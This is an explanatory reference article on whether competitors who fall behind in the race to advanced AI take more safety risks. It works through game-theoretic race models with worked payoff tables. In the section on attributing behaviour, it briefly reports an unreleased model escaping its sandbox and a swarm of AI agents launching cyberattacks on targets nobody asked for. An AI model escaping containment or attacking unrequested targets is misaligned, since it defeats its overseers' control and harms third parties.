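# Does falling behind in the race to advanced AI make developers and states take more risks?

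## What being behind means and why it might change behaviour

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to develop advanced artificial intelligence first. Many competitors expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and perhaps soon afterwards to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The technology could also cause disasters if someone misuses it or its developers lose control of it. Precautions take time and computing power, so a competitor that takes fewer of them can usually go faster. The danger may therefore depend on who is ahead and who is behind, as well as on the speed of the race. A company or state that has fallen behind might take risks it would have refused while ahead, or it might drop out. A leader close to winning might also be tempted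 to take risks.

In the first of two parallel races, companies compete for customers and investment. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes this as a contest for a commercial prize in which a company that speeds up improves its own odds of winning but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would harm all of them. The main American competitors are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In September 2026, they and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. China has more competitors. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of Chinese developers.

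The second race is between the United States and China, and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that it will intensify. Some strategists think that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say that a racing narrative has taken hold in Washington, where President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. They doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, China, the state that is behind, may not be pursuing the goal that the United States assumes it is.

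### Leader, laggard, gap, prize and enmity

The leader in a race is the competitor that is ahead, and a laggard, or follower, is one that is behind it. The gap between them can be a difference in capability, such as a difference in test scores, or the number of months since the leader was where the laggard is now. The prize is whatever the winner gains over the losers, which might be most of a very large market for a company or military superiority for a state. At the extreme, a state might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

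Enmity is how bad a rival's victory is for a competitor, compared with a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early formal model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) write it as a number e and give a team a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A company could have high enmity in this sense towards a rival it admires, if losing would bankrupt it.

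At the end of November 2026 the leading public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. America's lead over China is fairly clear, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at about six and a half months. The lead among American companies is much less settled. Fable 5.2 had only just moved past Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and the index leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Meta trails Anthropic on the index but leads every Chinese developer, so whether it counts as behind depends on which rival its managers compare it with.

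### What a laggard can do

The response that worries people most is corner-cutting, which means accepting a higher chance of accident or misuse to move faster. A company can cut corners without switching off a safeguard. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, research to make models more capable and research to make them safer, so a company that is behind can free up computing power to catch up by doing less safety research.

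A follower can also act against the leader, through anything from theft and sabotage to military attack. A mild form is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which lets a follower copy abilities cheaply. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic complained in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by doing this without permission; several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came that way. Cyberattacks on a rival's systems are more serious, and strikes on its data centres more serious still. Rendall and colleagues take both possibilities seriously, including preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, though they find it hard to imagine either nuclear power starting a war over research that looks harmless. Theft and corner-cutting do not always go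 together, because a follower that can copy the leader's work has less need to hurry its own.

A laggard may instead give up. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a competitor which learns it is far behind may cede the prize, and that this lowers the risk of disaster. A laggard can also give up only in part. In July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, Amazon stopped developing most of its own models but kept one research group working on a new one, and it remained one of the biggest investors in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company in that position has arranged to share in the prize whoever wins it, which lowers its enmity in the sense used above.

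Finally, a laggard can ask for restraint, hoping that a pause or a common rule will keep the gap from widening. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Leaders ask for restraint too. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry should slow the rate at which its models improve.

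### Close and distant followers

How far behind a laggard is may matter more than whether it is behind. A close follower is unlikely to win if it proceeds carefully, but a shortcut gives it a real chance. A distant follower will probably lose either way, so a shortcut adds a lot of danger and barely improves its chances. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds something like this in a model of two rival states. The laggard cuts corners when enmity is high and its capability is fairly close to the leader's. When it is weak, or only moderately hostile, it avoids cutting corners unless it catches up.

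A small calculation makes the logic visible. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented. The payoffs are those of Armstrong and colleagues: winning is worth 1, a rival's win 1 − e, and a disaster 0. Suppose that a competitor who acts safely wins with chance p. It then gets 1 with chance p and 1 − e with chance 1 − p, which comes to

1 − e(1 − p).

Now offer it a shortcut. With chance d the shortcut causes a disaster, and the competitor gets nothing. Otherwise it runs the same race with a better chance of winning, p′. The shortcut is worth

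(1 − d)(1 − e(1 − p′)).

The table sets d at 0.1 throughout, a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

| Competitor | e | p | p′ | Value of acting safely | Value of the shortcut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | Safe |
| Close follower | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.63 | Shortcut |
| Distant follower | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.4725 | Safe |
| Close follower, low enmity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.846 | Safe |
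| Leader, larger gain on offer | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Shortcut |

In the first three rows, only the close follower gambles. If its enmity were 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would stop. No shortcut this dangerous could then benefit it, because even certain victory would be worth only 0.9 after allowing for the risk of disaster, while being careful is worth 0.91.

The last row is the one to keep in mind. The leader in the first row stays safe because the shortcut raises its chance of winning by only 0.1. Offer it the same increase that the close follower had, 0.3, and it gambles too. Position works here almost entirely through how much the shortcut improves the odds. There is one small exception, which a little algebra brings out. The shortcut pays when

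(1 − d) × e × (p′ − p) > d × (value of acting safely).

The left side is the gain from better odds, and the right side is what a disaster would destroy. A leader has more to lose, so it needs a bigger improvement in its chances before it will gamble. With these numbers, the leader needs an improvement of about 0.19, the close follower 0.12 and the distant follower 0.11. Although the distant follower needs the least, it stays safe because the available shortcut improves its chances by only 0.04. It would take the risk if a technology let stragglers leap to the front.

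The example assumes, rather than proves, that close followers are the dangerous ones, because it gives them the largest improvement. The assumption is somewhat plausible, since a leader that will probably win anyway has little room to improve and a distant follower has too much ground to make up. But a leader with a close rival might gain a lot from a shortcut, and the first row of the table would then be wrong for that leader.

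Other simplifications bias the result in different directions. The rival neither answers a shortcut with one of its own nor causes a disaster. If the leader did respond, the follower's 0.4 would shrink and the total danger would grow. The chance of disaster is the same for everybody, although a laggard might well understand the technology less. The close follower in the second row would return to acting safely if its own d were above about 0.21. Every competitor knows all these chances and cares only about the average result, which leaves out panic and pride. None of them can steal, attack or save money by quitting. The sum also leaves out people outside the race, who would suffer in a disaster although they had no chance of winning the prize.

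### Why it is hard to blame position for behaviour

Comparing how careless the leaders and those behind them are can be badly misleading, because carelessness helps to decide who is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race in which an Unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps forward and a Safe one moved them 1. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. Yet the winners had, on average, chosen Unsafe more often than the losers, so someone who saw only the final standings would conclude that leaders are more reckless. The researchers could tell that players took more risks when behind because they had a record of every choice in every round, but nobody has such a record for AI companies.

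Events also affect how much risk a developer takes, which makes the effect of its position in the race harder to isolate. In August 2026 OpenAI, the front-runner, slowed its training shortly after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Meta, a follower, was speeding up at the time, judging by the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. This contrast doesn't show that being ahead made OpenAI more careful, because a follower whose model had escaped might have slowed its training too.

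Competitors' stated motives do not settle much about whether their position in the race drives their behaviour. When Amodei called for a slower pace, he cited the accelerating speed of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason concerns his company's place in the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning at the time, and a winning company would gain from a rule that held the others back. Both explanations could be true. Responses to the call did not divide by position either. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, supported it, as did Elon Musk of xAI, which had more ground to make up. The leading government and the one behind it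 both objected. Trump rejected a slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

It is also hard to know what position a competitor thinks it holds, and people act on the gap they believe exists. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently tested months behind, yet many people in Washington still talk as if China were catching up or about to win, often because of its electricity supply or its pool of engineers. When she asked how large a lead would allow a slowdown, nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. A leader that thinks this way may behave just like a close follower, and a study that classified it by its test scores would attribute its behaviour to being ahead.

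Several kinds of evidence get around parts of this problem. Formal models can show exactly when a gamble is worth taking, and experiments can separate the effect of people's position from the effect of their character. Data from sport, finance and research contests cover many real decisions, though with smaller stakes. The history of preventive attack, strategic assessments and simulations all bear on what states might do about a rival's rise. The conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence and the hardest to interpret. Measurements of their leads help to show whether today's laggards are close behind the leaders or far behind.

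## Models in which each team chooses its level of safety once

In the previous section's table, a follower could take a shortcut while the leader did nothing in response. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the source of the table's payoffs, every team chooses how careful to be and expects its rivals to choose just as shrewdly. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach this equilibrium by each cutting safety a little, then a little more as the others respond.

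The race has n teams. A team's capability, c, is how fast it could build the AI if it took no precautions. It is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety), and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The payoffs are again 1, 1 − e and 0.

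μ determines how much precautions affect the result. Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If μ is 10, two teams will differ in capability by more than a point about four times in five. In those races, the weaker team could not win even by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.5, any team can overtake any other by giving up half a point of safety. When μ is near 0, the only equilibrium is for no team to take any precautions.

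### What the teams know about each other

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is less odd than it sounds, because researchers may know their resources well and still have little idea how hard AI is to build. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the trim gains the team εse/μ. It costs ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and would now run a slightly larger risk. The two balance at

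s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, it is exactly 1, and there is no risk of disaster.

Now let each team learn its own capability, x, but nobody else's. It beats all its rivals with probability (x/μ)^(n − 1), and the same balancing of gain and loss gives

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1 this is x/2, so a team with capability 0.4 chooses safety of 0.2 and a team with 1.6 chooses 0.8. The strong team expects to win, and lowering its safety would mostly spoil victories it was going to have. The weak team seldom wins, so extra risk costs it little. Being weak does make a team careless here, yet the carelessness never changes the result. Scores still rise with capability, and the strongest team always wins. A dangerous winner appears only when every team is weak and the best of them is weak too.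 With μ = 2 that makes the risk of disaster 1/3.

Finally, let every team see every capability. Call the strongest team's lead over the second Δ, and suppose that the leader chooses safety s. The second team starts Δ points behind, so it can win only with a safety just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will undercut the leader if

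s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety that its rival will not undercut, or total safety if its lead is at least e. At e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses safety of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. At e = 0.5, the same lead gives safety of 0.4. When e = 1 and μ = 2, the average risk of disaster over all the leads that two teams might have is 5/12.

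### Why a close laggard makes the leader dangerous

The leader stays at that level because of the second team's choice of safety. Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park calculated that when the team with the highest score is sure to win, the second team sets its safety at 1 − e times the leader's. If the leader's lead is smaller than e, this makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful. At e = 1, the second team takes no precautions.

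The laggard is therefore more reckless than the leader, but this does no direct harm, because the laggard loses and only the winner's AI can go wrong. All of the danger comes from the leader, which would choose total safety if the laggard were not there. With e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80% when the laggard is 0.2 behind to 20% when it is 0.8 behind, and to zero when it is 1 or more behind.

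This reverses the first row of the earlier table, in which the leader stayed safe because a shortcut barely improved its odds. A leader with a close rival is certain to win at a safety level of Δ/e and certain to lose at any higher level, so the last small cut in safety decides whether it wins. Copying is also less reassuring in this model. It may spare a follower the need to hurry, but it also narrows Δ, and the leader would respond to a smaller Δ by taking fewer precautions, however the follower got closer.

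Enmity is easier to change than the gap. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. The promise lowers enmity because a firm forfeits less by losing the race. If firms pledge half the prize, and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625 under their formula. A firm leading by 0.2 would then choose safety of 0.32 instead of 0.2. This improvement is modest for such a large pledge, and it depends on the firms believing that the winner will pay.

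### Whether it is safer not to know

The table gives the chance of disaster under the equilibrium formulas for several races. The first row is the example used above.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

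Ignorance is safest in every row, so knowledge of capability is what Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard, meaning true knowledge that leaves people worse off. In the first two rows, it is most dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability, because a disaster is then possible whenever the best two are close, which stays fairly likely as μ grows. If teams know only their own capability, a disaster requires all of them to be weak, and the chance of that shrinks very fast. In the last row, where enmity is low and capability counts for little, knowing only one's own capability is more dangerous than knowing everyone's.

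Extra teams add danger in most cases, as the third row shows. The exception is a race in which capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In a large enough market, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

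AI companies are somewhere between the last two columns. They can test each other's released models, but they have to guess about the ones their rivals hold back. Trager and his co-authors illustrate the effect of a wrong guess with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own quickly, and by 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The example is good evidence that a country will hurry when it thinks it is behind, but weaker evidence about safety, since a country can build many missiles without building them carelessly.

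### How much depends on the assumptions

In the version published in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues made their advice conditional on the results holding in more realistic models. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call two of the assumptions unrealistic: that the team with the higher score is certain to win, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

The first of these matters most for the danger from a close laggard. If the smallest edge decides the race, undercutting the leader by a hair wins everything. Trager and his co-authors replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. In their two-team race, the chance of winning is

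1/(1 + exp(−m × lead in score)),

where m is what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 in score wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, so nobody has any reason to skimp and both states choose total safety. Risk mostly rises with m from there. Luck does let the careless laggard win sometimes, which adds danger, but it also makes a shortcut less valuable to both sides, and this second effect is usually the larger. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, letting both states see the gap is worse than keeping capabilities private only if m is above about 6. One part of the original result survives: total ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing one's own capability alone.

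Nobody can measure how decisive the race to advanced AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues think luck explains why leading AI laboratories published their results and still spent heavily on safety research, which the original model does not predict. Luck might explain this, but so would low enmity, or customers who refuse to buy unsafe products. Trager and his co-authors expect races to become more decisive as the route to the technology gets clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their findings. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work quite accurately, and it later went ahead with the Trinity test although some of its scientists still worried about igniting the atmosphere. This fits what Trager and his co-authors expect, but the United States had entered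 the war in between, so enmity had risen too. If they are right about AI, a close follower would do more harm near the end of the race than it does now.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a cruder model, in which countries can only pause, with no risk, or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Here too, more certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence might encourage a confident front-runner to race. But with only two fixed levels of safety to choose from, the leader cannot give up only as much safety as its rival forces it to, which is the behaviour that drives the older model.

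The assumption that losers are harmless makes laggards look safer than they are. A company that is going to lose can still have an accident during the race, and in the equilibrium above it is the less careful of the two. When Trager and his co-authors let both states' safety count, the total risk went up, partly because each state now bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 1, giving both states' safety equal weight halves the level each chooses, unless the race was mild enough to leave some slack. Weak states sometimes become more careful, because their precautions now matter even if they lose, but this effect is too small to offset the rest. With this change, a close laggard adds to the risk directly, as well as through its effect on the leader.

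Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class both this model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static games, in which firms decide once and for all. A team therefore cannot change course after falling behind. A leader cannot move fast to build a lead and then use it to take more care later, and a laggard cannot hold back until it has caught up, as it does under some conditions in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Teams also cannot punish a rival for cutting corners. The model shows how careful teams will be at a given gap, but not how they will behave as the gap changes. It also does not let a laggard with no chance of winning save money by quitting, although a laggard more than e behind has no effect on the leader anyway.

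### A race in which the finish may be near or far

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied a race with many rounds in which each developer follows a fixed rule from start to finish. They simulated a population of developers, 100 in the main runs, to see which rule spreads, rather than working out an equilibrium. The developers race in pairs, and those doing badly tend to copy the rules of those doing well.

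In each round, a developer plays Safe or Unsafe. Playing Safe costs money and moves the developer one step, while playing Unsafe costs nothing and moves it v steps, where v is 1.5 in the main example. (Han and colleagues write this speed as s, which already stands for safety here.) Each round brings in revenue, which the two developers share according to speed. The first to finish takes a far larger prize, 10,000 compared with 4 a round. A developer that always plays Unsafe loses all its earnings to a disaster with probability r, and one that plays Unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Inspectors may also catch a developer playing Unsafe, which then earns nothing that round.

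Each team chooses one of three rules: always Safe, always Unsafe, or a copying rule that starts with Safe and then repeats its rival's choice from the previous round.

When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Two Safe developers get half of it each, on average. Two Unsafe developers do too, v times sooner, if they survive. The Safe pair is better off per round if 1 > v(1 − r), or

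r > 1 − 1/v.

Safe play needs a much higher risk than this before it spreads. An Unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a Safe one and half from another Unsafe one, 3/2 in total, while a Safe developer gets half from its own kind and nothing from an Unsafe rival. The Safe rule therefore has the advantage only if 1/2 > (3/2)v(1 − r), or

r > 1 − 1/(3v).

With v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, all the developers would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe play takes over anyway. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include one who ignores safety and wins. Copying does not help in a short race, because the copier falls behind in the first round, then only matches its rival's speed and never catches up.

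In a very long race, the distant prize hardly matters, and developers depend on the revenue from each round. One bad first round then makes little difference, so the copying rule works well. With no inspections, and with a Safe round costing 1 out of revenue of 4, copiers have the advantage over Unsafe developers once r is above 0.25, compared with 0.78 in the short race. If AI developers resemble these simulated ones at all, believing that the finish is near could make them less safe even if the same developer stays ahead.

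Han and colleagues also find that in a long race, safety can spread even when developers would earn more if everyone were unsafe. With the same numbers, this happens when r is between 0.25 and 0.5, and they recommend encouraging risk in such cases. That advice deserves some suspicion because welfare in the model means the developers' average earnings, which leaves out anyone else whom a disaster might hurt.

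None of the three rules depends on a team's position in the race. A copier plays the same way whether it is one step behind or fifty. But it falls behind only when its rival plays Unsafe, and it then plays Unsafe itself, so an observer might attribute its choice to the gap when it was only copying its rival's last move. In an experiment based on this kind of race, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people responded to both the gap and their rival's last move.

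## Models in which a follower can gamble or catch up

In the early 1980s, economists began to model patent races in which firms can react to falling behind. They used these models to study whether a follower stays in the race and whether it bets on projects that will probably fail. No firm in the models can cause a disaster, so they don't cover choices about safety.

### When a follower gives up

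The discouragement effect is the tendency of a competitor far behind to reduce its effort or give up. In theory, it can affect even a firm that is barely behind. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe two firms that do research at the same fixed pace, one of which started slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been working. The patent is valuable enough to repay one firm's research costs, but if both firms carry on to the end, both lose money on average. In the only equilibrium, the firm that started later quits at once, however small the other's head start.

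Both firms lose money at first and become more productive as they learn. If both continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and it would never quit after that. The follower would still expect a loss, so it would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime and quits, even if it is almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery first.

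A follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of becoming the favourite, and Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. If research comes in stages, a follower who is lucky in the first stage can overtake a more experienced leader. If each firm sees its rival's efforts only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. In this second case secrecy keeps the follower in the race, and as the delay shrinks to zero, the follower again quits at once.

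How far this applies to AI depends on the prize. The follower quits because the patent cannot support two competitors. If two AI companies could each expect a profit with the other still competing, neither would have to quit, even if one had a small head start.

Other models produce a more gradual effect. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Where the gap is decisive, the follower may have no influence at all. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival.

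### Why a follower that stays takes long shots

Suppose a follower is two steps behind, and each side has time for one more project. An ordinary project brings one step for certain. A speculative one has a 20% chance of bringing four steps and otherwise brings none, for an average of 0.8 steps. If the leader chooses the ordinary project, the follower is sure to lose by doing the same. The speculative project is worse on average, but it gives the follower a 20% chance of winning.

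Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance*, gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe technology and the laggard the risky one throughout a long race. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* has a similar result for a two-stage race, in which the leader also invests more. In Cabral and Anderson's *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, patient competitors play safe when well ahead and take risks when well behind. Under a simple condition, both also take risks when neither has much of a lead.

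*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models both gambling and quitting. Two competitors pay a running cost for as long as they stay in the race. Only the one currently ahead can win, and the win comes at a random time. Each can make steady progress or take a risky move that may throw it forwards or backwards. The follower gambles when the gap is up to a certain size and quits when it is larger. Within that limit, it gambles no matter how poor the risky move's average result is, because steady progress would never close the gap.

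The size of that gap has a fairly simple formula if the risky move is as good on average as steady work and nobody discounts the future. Solving Liu's equations for this case, the follower quits at a gap of

(u/√(2λ)) × arccosh((φ + √(φ² + 8))/4).

Here u is how widely the results of a year's gambling vary, and φ is λ times the prize, divided by the yearly running cost. Suppose that the leader takes two years on average to win, and that a year of gambling typically leaves a competitor one year's progress above or below where steady work would have put it. If the prize is worth four years of running costs, the follower quits when it is 0.8 years behind. It quits at 2.3 years behind if the prize is worth 20 years of costs, and at 3.9 years if it is worth 100. The function arccosh grows about as slowly as a logarithm, so even an enormous prize only moderately increases how far behind the follower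 can be before it quits.

Liu's leader plays safe if the risky move is no better on average than steady work. If the move is moderately better, the leader takes it too, but only when the follower is close to quitting. One lucky jump would then drive the follower out, and a failure would probably still leave the leader ahead. (If the move is much better than steady work, both sides take it all the time.)

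A follower can also gamble by taking a different approach from the leader. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, imagines two laboratories choosing between materials for a superconductor. If both test the same material, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them doesn't change. A leader far enough ahead therefore wants to copy the follower, while the follower wants to test a different material. If one material is slightly more promising, the leader tends to choose it and the follower tends to choose the other, so on average the follower falls further behind. Cabral suspects that the strategy becomes much more complicated with more than two competitors, as in AI.

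In these models, if a speculative project fails, only the firm that chose it bears the loss. An AI company that stakes its budget on an unusual design is gambling in this sense, but it may still be careful about safety. The theory is relevant to disasters only if the speculative projects that attract a follower also happen to be unsafe.

### A gamble that endangers both sides

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race in which an attempt to win that is unlikely to succeed is itself dangerous. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and a state below level 3 moves up one level per period with probability α. At the start of each period, both states see both levels, then simultaneously decide whether to wait or to deploy the technology, which means building it and trying to gain a decisive advantage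 with it.

A state at level 2 can deploy a level-2 version, or a less capable level-1 version that it understands better. A state at level 1 has only the level-1 version, so its one safe option is to wait. Versions can differ in how the technology is used as well as in its design. For example, President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, which made a fast response more certain and an unintended war more likely.

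Each deployment leads to victory, disaster or nothing, in which case the race goes on. The probability of disaster is δ0 if a state deploys the most powerful version it can, and a smaller δ1 if it deploys the version one level below. The probability that nothing happens is σ1 for a level-1 version and a smaller σ2 for a level-2 version. If both states deploy, the more powerful version gets the first chance, and if the versions are equal, a coin toss decides which goes first. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk.

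In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1, where e is less than 1. These are the payoffs of the earlier models with 1 subtracted from each. The model may have several equilibria, and they study the one with the lowest overall risk of disaster, so their results describe rivals who coordinate as well as they can.

The laggard's decision depends mostly on e(1 − σ1). The second part, 1 − σ1, is the chance that a level-1 deployment settles the race one way or the other. With the risk of disaster held fixed, it measures how well the laggard's weaker technology works. There are three cases:

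- If e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, nobody deploys anything before level 3, and there is no risk.
- If it is above 2δ1 but no higher than a threshold τ, the laggard waits, and the overall risk is higher once it has caught up.
- If it is above τ, the laggard gambles, and the overall risk is lower once it has caught up.

The first boundary comes from the case of two states tied at level 2. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing the race, for an expected loss of e/2. Deploying the safer version settles the race with probability 1 − σ1 but adds a risk of δ1, so deployment is worthwhile only if e(1 − σ1)/2 is greater than δ1.

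The second boundary has no such simple formula, but the proof places it between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1. When knowledge arrives very slowly and the leader is already deploying its safer version, the laggard gambles if e(1 − σ1) > δ0 − (1 − e)δ1. The left side is what the laggard gains from a chance to avoid losing, and the right side, which is roughly δ0, is the extra danger. The proof applies when δ1 is low, δ0 is intermediate, and knowledge arrives slowly enough or quickly enough, though numerical calculations gave similar results over a wider range.

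The table shows the equilibrium for invented numbers. A state's most powerful version causes a disaster 12% of the time, and the leader's safer version does so 1% of the time. Level-2 versions settle the race 35% of the time, and each state has a 10% chance per period of learning more.

| Enmity (e) | 1 − σ1 | Laggard's choice | Risk of disaster with a gap | Risk once the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
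| 0.05 | 0.20 | Waits | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | Waits | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | Waits | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | Gambles | 25% | 3.7% |

In the last row, each of the laggard's attempts has an 8% chance of victory and a 12% chance of disaster. It tries anyway, because if it waits it will probably lose, which is 80% as bad as a disaster. Once it reaches level 2, it deploys something just as capable with a 1% risk of disaster. The middle rows show that, with these numbers, catching up makes a desperate laggard far safer but a patient one only very slightly more dangerous.

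The laggard in this model is always exactly one level behind, so the model represents being too far behind as having a weak technology, one that would seldom win even if the laggard took every risk. The third row shows this case, in which the laggard behaves like the distant follower in the first section's table, and for the same reason.

### Why the leader may hurry too

A leader facing a gambling laggard might lose the race or suffer a disaster that the laggard causes. Winning quickly removes both dangers, which gives the leader a reason to deploy a more dangerous version of its AI. In the last row of the table, the leader still narrowly prefers its safer version. If its most powerful version settled the race 45% of the time instead of 35%, the leader would deploy it and accept a 12% risk of disaster each time. It would keep to the safer version if the laggard waited.

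In the previous section, a close laggard forced the leader to give up safety to stay in front. Here the leader may take risks because it fears the laggard's recklessness, even if it hardly minds losing. With the 45% figure, the risk of disaster rises to 30% while there is a gap. It is still about 25% after the laggard catches up, because tied states now use their most powerful versions too. Catching up therefore makes the race much safer only if the rivals would be restrained once they were level.

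### How a safer technology can raise the risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Using the original 35% figure, consider two states tied at level 2, with enmity of 0.8. Each deploys the 1% version because the powerful 12% version is too dangerous, and the overall risk is 3.7%. If researchers reduce the danger of the powerful version from 12% to 9.5%, both states switch to it, and the overall risk rises to about 24%. Further improvements reduce the overall risk, but it returns to its original level only when the danger of the powerful version falls below about 1.5%.

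Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found the same pattern in a race with a gap. In their example with enmity of 0.3, all states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above 17% the laggard waits, and above about 20% even tied states use only the safer version. Higher enmity makes risk compensation less likely, since very hostile states may already be deploying their most dangerous technology, in which case making it safer reduces the danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they have a large one, or work on making the less powerful version safer.

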